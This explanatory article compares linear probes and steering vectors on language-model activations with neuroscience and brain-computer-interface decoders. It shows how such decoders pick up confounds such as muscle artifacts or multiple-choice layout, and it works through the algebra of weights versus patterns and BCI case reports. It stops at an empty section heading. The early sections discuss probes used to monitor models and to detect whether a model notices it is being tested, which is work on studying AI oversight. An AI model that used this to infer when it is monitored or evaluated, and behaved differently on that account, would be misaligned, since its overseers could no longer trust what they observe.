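# When probes on model activations decode confounds instead of the intended concept

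## Decoders, confounds and the signals they read

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether a statement in it is true, from the numbers a language model computes while processing the text. Researchers use probes to find out what a model represents, and sometimes to monitor it. Probes resemble an older method in neuroscience, where classifiers predict from brain recordings what a person sees, remembers or intends. They also resemble brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which turn recorded brain activity into commands for a device. All of these are decoders. A decoder learns whatever pattern in the signals best predicts the labels in its training data, which may not be the pattern its designer had in mind. When another variable accompanies the target (the concept or intention the designer wants to measure), a decoder can do well by detecting that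 variable, called a confound, instead of the target.

Both fields have clear examples. McFarland, Sarnacki and colleagues (2004), in *Brain-computer interface (BCI) operation*, followed seven people learning to move a cursor with their brain rhythms, and found two whose early hits apparently came from muscle activity, mainly in the forehead. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined a probe meant to detect whether a model is being tested. It flagged 94.5% of ordinary user requests when they were laid out like benchmark items, such as multiple-choice questions. Both decoders worked by the usual standard, since the cursor reached its target more often than chance and the probe separated its two training classes almost perfectly. But engineers design BCIs for completely paralysed people, who have little use for a cursor controlled by forehead muscles,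 and a safety team can learn very little about what a model has noticed from a detector of multiple-choice layout.

### What scalp electrodes record

Most brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) rely on electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Each electrode gives a voltage relative to a reference electrode. A single neuron's signal is far too faint to detect. *Concurrent fNIRS and EEG for Brain Function Investigation*, a review of recording methods, explains that the measurable signal arises when tens of thousands of parallel neurons in the cortex are active in synchrony, so that their small currents add up. After passing through the skull and scalp, the signal is typically a few microvolts. Nicolas-Alonso and Gomez-Gil (2012), in *Brain Computer Interfaces, a Review*, divide it into frequency bands, of which the mu rhythm (about 8 to 12 cycles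 per second) and the beta rhythm (about 12 to 30) matter most for movement. The strength of these rhythms over the sensorimotor cortex changes when a person moves or imagines moving. A BCI decoder can be as simple as a weighted sum of these strengths at one or two electrodes.

An EEG electrode registers any voltage that reaches it, and a recorded signal that does not come from the brain is called an artifact. Muscles produce artifacts because the electrodes sit on or near them. *Interference of tonic muscle activity on the EEG* lists the muscles of the forehead, temples, eyes, neck and ears. Filtering by frequency does not solve the problem, because the electrical signal of muscle (electromyography, EMG) overlaps with the range that a conventional EEG filter passes, 0.1 to 70 cycles per second.

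*Combining EEG and eye tracking* (Plöchl, Ossandón and König, 2012) details several ways the eyes affect the voltage recorded at the scalp. The front of the eyeball is positively charged and the back negatively charged, so when the eye turns, its small electric field turns too, and the scalp voltage changes roughly in proportion to the size of the movement. A blink creates an electrical contact between the cornea and the surrounding skin, whichever way the eye is pointing. The muscles that turn the eye add a brief spike that hardly depends on how far the eye moves, so it also appears during the tiny involuntary movements people make while staring at a fixed point. Eye signals are generally called electrooculography (EOG). All these artifacts can be far larger than the brain's own signals.

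Even a large artifact is a confound only if it varies with the target. A blink at a random moment just adds noise, which doesn't help a decoder. Plöchl and colleagues note that involuntary eye movements differ systematically between mental states, and that small systematic artifacts add up over many trials, whereas random ones would average out.

### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for every token, typically a list of thousands of numbers. These vectors are the model's activations, and they correspond to the electrode voltages in a BCI.

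To train a probe, a researcher collects texts with and without the target, runs them through the model while its weights stay fixed, and saves the activations at a chosen layer. Each text has to yield a single vector. Devbunova took the vector of the last token, which can carry information from everything before it, while Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, averaged over the tokens of the text. From the numbers h₁, h₂ and so on in that vector, the probe computes a score:

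s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Training means choosing the weights w and the constant b. Logistic regression, a common method, converts the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and adjusts the weights to make the correct labels of the training texts as probable as possible, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small.

Researchers often fit a separate probe at every layer and keep the best. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which used probes to find errors in a model's text, follows this pattern and scores each layer by cross-validation: the probe trains on four fifths of the examples, predicts the remaining fifth, and the roles rotate. The measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one:

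AUROC = Pr[s(positive) > s(negative)]

Suppose three positive texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two negative texts score 0.5 and 0.1. The positive text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not change with the threshold between "yes" and "no".

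Decodability is how well a decoder performs on held-out data of the same kind as its training data. Because the two sets are alike, a decoder can score well by using a confound. If nearly all the test prompts in a collection are multiple-choice questions, the same will be true in the held-out fifth, and a probe that detects layout will score well there.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The simplest way to compute one is to average the activations over each of two classes of text and subtract one mean from the other. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, did this for testing and deployment prompts at each of 80 layers and for six datasets, which gave 480 directions. Such a direction v can be used as a probe, by measuring how far a text's activations extend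 along it, or as an intervention, by replacing the activations h with h + αv during generation, where α sets the strength.

Subtracting one class's mean activation from the other's cancels what the classes share and keeps every average difference between them. Suppose the target concept shifts the activations by a vector u, a confound shifts them by c, and the two shifts add. If the confound is present in 90% of positive texts and 10% of negative ones, the difference of means is u + 0.8c, so the steering vector includes most of the confound's shift as well as the target's. Careful pairing reduces this problem but doesn't always remove it. In one pair from Nguyen and colleagues, the question is whether the model is aware of undergoing an evaluation, and the two versions differ only in the answer. The pair still contrasts "yes" with "no" and, unless the designer shuffles the answer letters,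 one letter with another.

### Two kinds of confound

The same eye movement can mislead a decoder in different ways. Mostert, Albers and colleagues (2018), in *Eye Movement-Related Confounds in Neural Decoding of Visual Working Memory Representations*, asked volunteers to remember a striped pattern while magnetoencephalography, the magnetic counterpart of EEG, recorded their brain activity. A decoder seemed to recover the orientation of the remembered stripes throughout the delay, but the volunteers' gaze had drifted slightly along the direction of the stripes. The decoder might therefore have picked up the eyeball's own magnetic field, or activity in the brain regions that control the eyes. It might also have picked up activity in visual cortex, which responds when the eye drifts and the dot at the centre of the screen lands on a different part of the retina.

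The field of the eyeball, like the muscles of the forehead, is a confound from outside the brain. In the other two scenarios, the signal is real brain activity, but it reflects a variable other than the intended one, either the position of a dot or the position of the eyes.

A BCI experiment shows the second kind without any contribution from eyes or muscles. In a common set-up, an arrow pointing left or right tells the user which hand to imagine moving, so the arrow differs between the classes just as the imagined movement does. Trocellier, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models*, trained decoders on recordings that began either when the arrow appeared or half a second later. Two deep-learning decoders were more accurate with the earlier start. Maps of what these decoders relied on pointed to early activity towards the back of the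 head, most likely the visual response to the arrow, although the rhythms of imagined movement should have dominated. The accuracy of an older method, which averages signal power over the whole recording and so discards timing, barely changed. In everyday use no arrow appears, so the deep-learning decoders would lose the extra accuracy.

The two kinds of confound call for different checks. Checking where a signal comes from helps catch confounds from outside the brain. Muscle activity is strongest towards the front of the head and spreads over a broad band of frequencies, whereas the mu rhythm occupies a narrow band and lies over the sensorimotor cortex, so a map and a spectrum can often distinguish them. Checking the source helps much less with confounds that arise within the brain. Mostert and colleagues point out that the response to a shifted dot would show up in visual areas, where one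 would also look for a visual memory, and that brain scanners unaffected by the eyeball's field would pick it up too.

Only the second kind has a direct counterpart in a language model. Mostert and colleagues wrote about brains, so this is an inference from how activations arise. A model computes its activations from the input text and its own weights, and no muscle activity can contaminate the recording. The nearest equivalent to that contamination would be an accident of the recording, such as running the two classes of text at different numerical precision. A researcher can rule that out by treating both classes alike, and the effect may be small in any case, since *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports closely matched results from one large model at two precisions. Layout, vocabulary and the source of a dataset all enter through the text, and the model processes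 them like everything else in it. Representing multiple-choice layout is presumably useful to the model, because it has to answer in that format. Proving that a probe reads something the model really computes therefore does almost nothing to show that it reads the intended concept, although the equivalent proof would be a substantial result for a BCI.

A researcher probing a model has its whole input, can change one word of it and run the model again, and can alter the activations directly. In a paper on the tools that neuroscience and AI interpretability share, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue that such precise manipulation lets interpretability researchers avoid some of the pitfalls neuroscientists face with decoders.

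### What a probe result can support

People can cite a high AUROC as evidence for three claims that are easy to confuse: that the activations contain the information, that the score measures the concept, and that the model uses the information.

The easiest thing to show with a probe is that information is present in a model's activations. Neuroscientists make a similar point about "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from the retina's signals, although the retina does not recognise objects. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, apply this to models. If each layer computes only from the one before, anything decodable at a late layer is also decodable earlier, given a flexible enough probe. Success is more informative when the probe is linear, meaning it can only take a weighted sum of the activations, because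 it shows that a later stage could extract the information in one simple step. Ivanova and colleagues caution that most steps between layers in language models are not linear, so such a probe is an imperfect guide to what the model itself could extract.

A perfect AUROC does not show that a score measures only its target. Klein illustrates this with restaurant reviews, where good service is the target and good food is the confound. One score is 1 for good service and 0 for bad. Another adds 0.5 for good food, so its possible values are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Both scores have an AUROC of 1, because every review with good service gets at least 1 and every review with bad service gets at most 0.5. But the second score changes when only the food changes. To tell the scores apart, one has to hold the service fixed and vary the food. Klein borrows this idea from psychological measurement, where a test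 should not depend on a neighbouring trait once the intended trait is held constant.

A probe reads a model's activations, so it can't show whether the model uses a property in its behaviour. Ivanova and colleagues cite an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes decoded a property that the experimenters had injected at random into half of the inputs, which suggests that a property can be decodable without mattering to the task. Evidence of use comes from interventions, such as removing a direction from the activations and observing what the model does. Interventions still leave open whether the direction represents the intended concept. For example, a steering vector of the form u + 0.8c may change a model's behaviour because the model responds to the confound c.

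### Earlier proposals to learn from neuroscience

According to Ivanova and colleagues, neuroscientists were training classifiers on brain activity from the early 2000s, and several groups began doing the same with artificial networks around 2016. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls linear probes essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, the standard way to decode information from patterns across a brain scan.

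Ivanova and colleagues made the first of two broad proposals to apply lessons from neuroscience to probing. They urged researchers to fix a study's goal before choosing how flexible the probe should be and whether it should predict features from activations, as most probes do, or activations from features. A probe of the second kind, called an encoder, shows how much of the activity a feature accounts for. Their paper discusses artifacts in the data in a single sentence. He and colleagues made the second proposal, which they call multilevel interpretability. It holds that researchers should study a model's behaviour, algorithms and components as separate levels, as brain scientists do. Probes belong to the level of algorithms, and the paper repeats neuroscience's main reservations about them, including that a decoder may pick up features that merely correlate with the target and that the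 system may not need the information a decoder finds.

Both papers recommended encoders, which were then rare in work on language models. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) has since introduced one that reconstructs activations from several features at once, which lets researchers account for correlations between features. The method is still observational, so it cannot show what the model does with those features.

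## Why an accurate linear decoder can measure the wrong variable

As in the restaurant reviews, a score for good service can also rise with good food and still have a perfect AUROC. Klein gives the general form of such a score as T + αN, where T and N are 1 when the target and the confound, respectively, are present and 0 when they are absent. Changing N alone changes the score by α, but the AUROC is 1 for any α between 0 and 1.

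In the example, the AUROC stays at 1 for any α below 1, even 0.99, where the confound moves the score almost as far as the target does. When α is above 1, a text that has only the confound outranks a text that has only the target, and the AUROC drops. How far it drops depends on how common such pairs are. If the confound matches the target in 90% of the texts in each class, 10% of positive texts lack the confound and 10% of negative texts have it, so only 1% of positive-negative pairs are ranked in the wrong order. The AUROC is then 0.99, even if the confound moves the score a thousand times as far as the target does.

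### How a correlation in the data enters the score

These scores are invented, and a trained probe might avoid such a mixture. A small model of the activations shows why it often won't. Suppose a text's activations are

h = aT + bN + noise

where a and b are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the noise averages zero and has nothing to do with T or N. Suppose also that N matches T in a share ρ of the texts in each class. The texts with the target then average a + ρb, and the texts without it average (1 − ρ)b. The difference of class means, which came to u + 0.8c in the earlier steering-vector example, is therefore

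v = a + (2ρ − 1)b

The probe v scores each text by the dot product v·h. Changing T from 0 to 1 while N stays fixed adds a to the activations and raises the score by v·a = 1. Changing only N from 0 to 1 adds b and raises the score by v·b = 2ρ − 1. The confound therefore has no effect at ρ = 0.5, but it moves the score 0.4 times as far as the target does at ρ = 0.7 and 0.8 times as far at ρ = 0.9.

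Klein ran a simulation of this kind with 256-dimensional activations and got a similar result. The confound's effect relative to the target's rose from about 0 at ρ = 0.5 to about 0.75 at ρ = 0.9. This held for both logistic regression and the difference of means.

The mixture also improves the probe's test results. If ρ = 0.9 and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, a score along a alone, which ignores the confound, has an AUROC of 0.92. The score along a + 0.8b reaches 0.95 on held-out texts of the same kind, because the confound helps predict the label there. On texts where the confound matches the target only half the time, the mixed score falls to 0.82, while the score along a alone stays at 0.92. A researcher who picks the probe with the best held-out AUROC would therefore pick the mixed one.

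Balancing the training data makes 2ρ − 1 zero, but this removes the confound's effect only if a and b are perpendicular. If they overlap, the difference of means on balanced data is still a, and changing N alone moves the score by a·b, the cosine of the angle between the two directions. When Klein simulated this case, the relative effect of the confound rose by more than 0.8 as the overlap grew, while the AUROC of standard probes changed by at most 0.03. Klein also found such overlap in real models, measuring cosines of 0.65 to 0.83 for good service and good food in restaurant reviews. A trained probe, unlike the difference of means, can reduce this effect by tilting its weights away from b. But the weights then no longer point along the target's direction, which is a problem for anyone trying to interpret them.

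### Weights and patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, described this problem for brain recordings. Researchers often treated a decoder's weights as a map, on which a large weight marked a channel that carried the signal. The paper's simplest counterexample has two channels. The first picks up a brain signal s together with a strong distractor d, such as the heartbeat, and the second picks up the heartbeat alone:

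x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The best decoder subtracts the second channel from the first, which gives exactly s. Its weights, (1, −1), are equal in magnitude even though the second channel contains no brain signal. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who could cut in the wrong place by using such weights to decide which tissue to remove.

The weights specify how to combine the channels so as to extract a signal. Haufe and colleagues distinguish them from the pattern, which specifies how strongly the extracted signal appears in each channel. For a decoder with a single output ŝ, a covariance transform converts one into the other:

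pattern = Σw / Var(ŝ)

Here w is the list of weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the channels, which records how much each one varies and how much they vary together. In the example, let s and d be independent, with variances S and D. The first channel then has variance S + D, the second has variance D, and their covariance is D. Multiplying Σ by the weights (1, −1) gives

Σw = (S + D − D, D − D) = (S, 0)

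The output ŝ equals s, so its variance is S. Dividing by S gives the pattern (1, 0), so the transform correctly locates the signal in the first channel only.

A decoder can even give its largest weight to a channel that carries no information about the class by itself. In another of the paper's examples, two classes have means of 1.5 and −1.5 in the first channel and identical means in the second, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best weights are proportional to (1, 2), so the second channel gets twice as much weight as the first. The second channel cancels noise in the first, which raises the correlation between the output and the class label from 0.83 to 0.92.

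In *Interpretability in Linear Brain Decoding*, Kia and Passerini (2016) used the same two-channel data to study what happens when a researcher chooses a decoder by accuracy. They trained decoders with increasingly strong penalties on the weights and compared each decoder's weights with the true axis, along which the classes differ. The best-performing decoder scored 0.988, where 1 means no prediction error, but the cosine between its weights and the true axis was only 0.45. A penalty strong enough to remove the second channel raised the cosine to 1 and lowered the score to 0.929. This worked because the true axis involved only one channel, and Haufe and colleagues warn that penalties don't make weights interpretable in general. In their simulation with 64 channels, the weights of an unpenalised decoder had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern, and two kinds of penalty raised this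 to 0.65 and 0.76. After the covariance transform, the correlation was at least 0.96 for all the decoders.

Real EEG recordings allow a physical check because a small current source in the brain produces a smooth, predictable map of voltages on the scalp. Haufe and colleagues extracted five components of the alpha rhythm (8 to 13 cycles per second) from a recording of a person resting with closed eyes. A single source in the brain reproduced each component's pattern with a correlation of 0.96 to 0.98, but the best-fitting source for each component's weights reached only 0.27 to 0.56. The largest weights lay over the middle of the head, even for components that came from the back.

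The decoder (1, −1) is still a perfect measurement of s by the test of varying one thing at a time, because its output doesn't change when the heartbeat changes. The pattern (1, 0) would be a worse probe, because its score is x₁, which contains the heartbeat, but it is better for an intervention. Adding (1, 0) to the channels increases s and leaves everything else alone, while adding (1, −1) would also lower the second channel, where s never appears. Similarly, the best direction for reading a concept from a language model need not be the best direction for steering the model.

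### Why the transform keeps the confound

The heartbeat in these examples is unrelated to the label. A confound is related to it by definition, and this changes what the transform can do. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a standard linear classifier, shows why. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean activations of the two classes and Σ is the covariance within each class, its weights are

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

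To get the pattern, multiply by Σ:

Σw = ΣΣ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) = μ₊ − μ₋

The covariance cancels, so the pattern is proportional to the difference of class means. Using the covariance of the whole data set changes only the pattern's length. As Haufe and colleagues point out, the pattern therefore adds no information beyond a comparison of the class averages one channel at a time. The proportionality is exact for LDA and ordinary least-squares regression, but only approximate for logistic regression and decoders with penalties.

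In the model of activations above, the difference of class means was a + (2ρ − 1)b, so at ρ = 0.9 even a correctly applied transform gives a pattern that contains 0.8b. The transform can even increase the confound's share relative to the target's. Suppose the noise variance is 0.25 in every direction. The variance within a class is then 0.25 along a but 0.34 along b, because the confound still varies within each class and adds ρ(1 − ρ) = 0.09. LDA divides the difference of means by these variances, which gives weights of 1/0.25 = 4 along a and 0.8/0.34 = 2.35 along b, so the confound moves the score 0.59 times as far as the target does. The transform multiplies by the variances again, which raises the ratio back to 0.8.

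Haufe and colleagues assume that the noise is uncorrelated with the extracted signal, and they write that no method in their comparison can separate processes that are correlated with each other. Two processes might be correlated because the brain activates them together or because the experimenter chose stimuli that vary together. According to the paper, analyzing the data cannot distinguish these cases. The transform describes whatever the decoder extracted, so if the decoder's output mixes brain activity with muscle activity, the pattern will accurately map the mixture.

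Large artifacts worsen the problem because covariance depends on a signal's size as well as its correlation with the label. Suppose the label and a brain signal each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, while a muscle artifact has a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of 0.1 with the label. The brain signal and the artifact then have covariances of 0.8 and 2 with the label, so the artifact dominates the pattern. Haufe and colleagues suggest examining correlations instead of covariances in such cases, which makes the brain signal stand out but doesn't remove the artifact. Similarly, a component with very large values in a language model can contribute heavily to the difference of class means even if it is only weakly related to the concept.

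### Patterns as concept vectors

Researchers studying image classifiers brought the distinction between weights and patterns into AI interpretability. They use concept activation vectors, which are directions in a network's activations that point from examples without a concept to examples with it. These vectors are usually the weights of a trained linear probe. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) applied the argument from Haufe and colleagues and proposed using the pattern instead. It also proved that, for a concept that is either present or absent, this pattern is the difference of class means. Steering vectors are usually computed as that difference, so they are already patterns, and applying the transform would not improve them.

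To test which vectors point the right way, Pahde and colleagues found the true direction by editing images. They added a timestamp to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and altered the parts of computer-generated birds. For each image, the true direction was the difference between a network's activations with and without the edit. In VGG16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers, the patterns were closer to this direction than the probe weights were, at every layer and for all three kinds of image. The weights were better at classifying whether images had the concept, as one would expect from the two-channel examples.

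The difference matters when researchers use a direction to change a network. Pahde and colleagues retrained networks to make their output depend less on a given vector, so that they would ignore the timestamp. Before the correction, a standard attribution method assigned 62% of the evidence for VGG16's predictions to the timestamp region. Correction with probe weights lowered this share to between 54% and 60%, depending on the type of probe, while correction with the pattern lowered it to 26%. The pattern's advantage was much smaller in the other two networks. In ResNet18, the share fell from 30% to 28% with the pattern and to 29% with every type of probe weights. In EfficientNet-B0, it fell from 55% to 52% with the pattern and stayed at 55% with the weights.

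These experiments support using patterns to handle noise, but the accompanying proof covers only noise that is independent of the concept label. Pahde and colleagues leave the separation of correlated concepts to future work, and one exception in their results may show why this matters. When they corrected ResNet18 on the brightened X-rays, three of the four kinds of probe weights gave higher accuracy on altered images (69%, 73% and 74%) than the pattern did (67%). They suggest that other relevant signals may have been correlated with the direction of the artifact.

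### A proof that clean probes are hard to train

In the examples so far, the confound helped the decoder, either as a clue to the label or by overlapping with the target. But Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use a confound even when the target's own features are sufficient for perfect accuracy. They call a feature concept-causal if changing the concept in the input changes the feature. A clean probe is one that uses only concept-causal features.

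The proof assumes conditions that should help a probe isolate the concept. The model's activations stay fixed, and the concept-causal features occupy separate coordinates from all other features. A linear rule that uses only the concept-causal features can classify every training example correctly. The activations are centred on zero, and the probe is trained to maximise its margin, the distance between its decision boundary and the nearest training examples.

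The theorem also assumes that the other features separate the two labels among the examples nearest to the clean probe's boundary. Under these conditions, the trained probe always gives the other features some weight, because tilting the boundary slightly towards them moves it away from all the nearest examples. More distant examples may come closer to the boundary, but if the tilt is small enough, they are still farther from it than the nearest examples. The tilted probe therefore has a larger margin, so the clean probe cannot be the best solution.

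Four training examples are enough to show the effect:

| Label | Concept feature | Other feature | Clean score | Score of the trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| +1 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 |
| −1 | −3 | 1 | −3 | −1.41 |

The clean probe uses only the concept feature and classifies all four examples correctly, with a margin of 1. The probe with the largest margin weights both features equally and also classifies every example correctly, with a margin of 1.41. The other feature agrees with the label in only two of the four examples, so it has no predictive value across the data set. It gets as much weight as the concept feature because it happens to agree with the label in the two hardest examples.

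An ordinary probe may nearly meet these conditions. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier results showing that logistic regression without a penalty approaches the maximum-margin solution if training continues long enough and a linear rule can separate the classes. A linear rule can usually separate them when activations have thousands of components and the training set has a few hundred texts. However, most researchers use a penalty on the weights, and the theorem doesn't cover probes trained that way. The theorem also shows that the weight on the other features is not zero but gives no lower limit for it. Their effect could be negligible or, as in the four examples, as large as the effect of the concept.

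Kumar and colleagues therefore propose a way to measure the dependence. They take the examples in which the usual correlation is broken, such as a sentence that contains a negation but does not contradict the one before it. On these examples they compare the probe's accuracy with that of a clean probe:

spuriousness = |1 − (accuracy of the probe / accuracy of a clean probe)|

If a clean probe classifies 90% of the examples correctly and the probe under test classifies 60% correctly, the result is 0.33. Training a probe on data in which the confound never changes approximates a clean probe. This requires labels for the confound, so the measure works only for confounds that someone has already identified. The paper's experiments, with text classifiers built on the language model RoBERTa, mainly test methods that use a probe to erase a concept.

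### Probes trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, deliberately built probes that were wrong. They tested only the image classifier ResNet50, not language models. For each of 148 kinds of object, such as cars, horses and buildings, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images that contained the object and 50 that did not. They then ran this probe on more images without the object and collected 50 that it wrongly accepted. Finally, they trained a new, misaligned probe to separate these false positives from ordinary negatives, so none of its training images contained the object it was supposed to detect.

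On test sets where half the images contained the object, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time on average and the misaligned ones 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two vectors for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, while the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that appear in similar scenes, had a similarity of 0.44. Generated images that strongly activated the "car" probe seemed to contain vegetation and stretches of road, which became less prominent when the researchers subtracted the part that the probe's vector shared with the misaligned "car" vector.

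Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from things that merely accompany the object. The accuracy figures give good reason to distrust a result of 81%, since a probe can reach most of that accuracy without any examples of the concept. The cosine similarity is weaker evidence. The misaligned probe was trained on false positives chosen because they scored high along the ordinary probe's direction, so the two probes would have some similarity even if the ordinary one detected the object itself. The false positives may also share real parts with the object. For example, a probe that learns to detect wheels and shiny metal from images of trucks has learned some features of cars.

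In another test, the researchers moved ResNet50's activations along the "dog" vector and recorded how its output changed. The scores for dog breeds rose about 70% of the time, while the scores for most other classes rose close to 50% of the time, as expected for an irrelevant direction. The vector therefore carried information about dogs, whatever else was mixed into it.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tried the difference of class means. In their visualisations, it was usually indistinguishable from the ordinary probe and responded to the same background scenery, as the algebra predicts when a confound is correlated with the label. They had more success with probes trained on object outlines to match the exact region each object occupied, which responded less to roads, water and grass. This method requires marking where the concept is. That is possible for a car in a photograph, but there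 is no obvious equivalent for a property such as truthfulness, which belongs to a whole statement rather than to particular words.

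## Case reports: muscle and eye activity mistaken for brain control

BCI researchers have accidentally built decoders similar to the misaligned probes that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues built deliberately. Muscle and eye activity leaves recognisable traces in a recording, so researchers could sometimes work out afterwards what a decoder had used.

### Seven people learning to move a cursor

McFarland and colleagues followed seven people, two of them with spinal cord injuries, through their first ten training sessions. On each trial a target filled the upper or lower half of the screen's right edge, and a cursor crossed the screen from left to right in two seconds. The user could move it only up or down, so guessing would hit the target half the time. The decoder measured the strength S of a rhythm, at 8–12 or 18–25 cycles per second, from one or two electrodes over the sensorimotor cortex.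 Ten times a second it moved the cursor vertically by

ΔV = b(S − a)

where b sets the speed and a is the average of S over the last three trials with each target. Because of this subtraction, a user who tenses the forehead all the time gains nothing, since the tension raises S and a alike. Muscle activity can steer the cursor to the target only if it differs between trials with upper and lower targets.

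The table gives each user's accuracy in the first session and in the last session with two targets. Users A to C did so well that they moved on to three targets after two or three sessions.

| User | First session | Last session | Signal that followed the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 100% | Brain rhythm throughout |
| B | 93% | 97% | Brain rhythm throughout |
| C | 81% | 93% | Brain rhythm throughout |
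| D | 68% | 96% | Muscle at first, then brain rhythm |
| E | 59% | 80% | Muscle at first, then brain rhythm |
| F | 78% | 58% | Muscle, fading over the sessions |
| G | 68% | 48% | Muscle, fading over the sessions |

The three users who steered with their brain rhythms from the start also had the highest accuracies in the first session. Among the other four, first-session accuracy did not predict who would improve. D and G both started at 68%, and F started higher than D or E. When the recordings showed muscle activity, the researchers urged users to relax their head muscles. D and E later learned real brain control, while F and G got worse as their muscle activity faded, which one would expect if that activity had been moving the cursor.

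Four of the seven users showed muscle activity, but this is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Five users came from a consecutive series, and the researchers picked the other two from many people seen over seven years as examples of muscle contamination.

### Diagnosis by location and frequency

To find out which signals followed the target, McFarland and colleagues calculated r², the squared correlation between signal strength and target position, across the scalp and at different frequencies. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if the target accounts for all the variation in the signal. Because each value is for a single electrode, a map of r² avoids a problem that Haufe and colleagues found with decoder weights, where an electrode can get a large weight just because it helps cancel noise.

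In user A, r² had sharp peaks in the mu and beta bands over the sensorimotor cortex and was close to zero on the forehead. In user D's first session, r² was modest across a wide range of frequencies, and at the frequency that controlled the cursor it was not significantly higher over the sensorimotor cortex than on the forehead. By the tenth session, D had sharp peaks like A's. User G's r² spectrum was broad at both locations in both sessions.

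This diagnosis depends on knowing what muscle activity looks like in scalp recordings. In *EMG contamination of EEG*, Goncharova, McFarland and colleagues (2003) measured it in 25 healthy adults. Participants raised their eyebrows or clenched their jaws to a set strength while a cursor showed how strongly the muscles were contracting. On average, the muscle signal extended from 0 to more than 200 cycles per second. It was strongest near the active muscle, peaking at 20–30 cycles per second for the forehead and 40–80 for the temples.

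Muscle signals varied between people in ways that the group average hid. Contracting a muscle at only 15% of full strength produced a signal near the top of the head, and in some people this signal extended down to 8 cycles per second, the lower edge of the mu band. Nearly everyone had a sharp muscle peak in the beta range that could be mistaken for a brain rhythm. These peaks fell at different frequencies in different people, so the average showed only a broad hump. The location of the strongest contamination also varied, and Goncharova and colleagues concluded that muscle contamination has no single characteristic map.

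They still expected a thorough analysis to recognise muscle activity in most cases. A muscle peak in the beta range usually comes with activity above 40 cycles per second, and when that is missing, the signal usually grows stronger towards the edge of the scalp. Detecting either sign requires many electrodes and a wide range of frequencies, including ones the decoder ignores.

### Comparing hits with misses

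A map can show that muscle activity follows the target, but not whether that activity helped the user hit the target. To check this, McFarland and colleagues recalculated r² separately for hits and misses in the third session. In users D and E, muscle activity was much more closely related to the target on misses than on hits. In users F and G, the relation was equally close on both or slightly closer on hits.

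McFarland and colleagues suggest that D and E tensed their faces in frustration when the task went badly, whereas F and G were moving the cursor with their muscles. Facial muscles tend to tense during difficult tasks. The 2009 review *Electromyogenic artifacts and electroencephalographic inferences* warns that muscle activity is sensitive to the psychological processes that EEG researchers want to study.

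Sorting trials by outcome could produce the same difference without any frustration. For example, a user's brain rhythm might always push the cursor towards the target, while forehead tension pushes it strongly up on a tenth of trials and strongly down on another tenth, whatever the target. Tension overrides the brain rhythm when the two conflict, which happens on half of the trials with tension, so a tenth of all trials are misses. On every miss, tension pushed away from the target, so tension and target direction are perfectly negatively correlated, with an r² of 1. Tension was absent in eight out of nine hits, so r² for the hits is only 0.11.

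A second imaginary user has no brain control, and their muscles push the right way on 70% of trials and the wrong way on the rest. The r² is 1 for both hits and misses, because squaring removes the sign. These two imaginary users resemble D and G. So comparing hits with misses can separate muscle activity that disturbs another source of control from muscle activity that is the only source, even if frustration plays no part.

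### A hand prosthesis controlled by the forehead

In an earlier case, the mistake was discovered only after publication. In *EEG-based control of a hand grasp neuroprosthesis*, Lauer and colleagues (1999) trained three people to control the strength of the beta rhythm at the front of the head. One of them used a neuroprosthesis, a device that makes a paralysed hand grasp by stimulating its muscles. After six months, all three could move a cursor to targets with more than 90% accuracy, and the neuroprosthesis user could handle several objects by using the supposed brain signal to control the device.

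The researchers also checked that arm movements and electrical stimulation of the muscles did not disturb the signal. This was a sensible test for a device that moves the hand, but it could not distinguish a brain signal from one from the forehead.

A year later the same team, with one new co-author, published a critical review of brain signals for such devices. *Brain–computer interfaces for communication and control* (Wolpaw, Birbaumer and colleagues, 2002) cites this review as showing that the forehead muscle was "largely or wholly responsible" for the control. McFarland and colleagues cite the same review when they say that the 1999 study was retracted on the basis of comprehensive analyses of location and frequency.

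The error was likely because the signal was beta-band activity from the front of the head, where Goncharova and colleagues later found forehead muscle activity to be strongest. Wolpaw and colleagues use the case to illustrate the danger of examining only one frequency band or one part of the scalp. They also note that people who can still move a single muscle, such as an eyebrow, can often communicate faster and more accurately with it than with a BCI of that time. Even a BCI with 90% accuracy would therefore be of little use to such a person if forehead muscle activity controlled it.

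### Eye movements too small to notice

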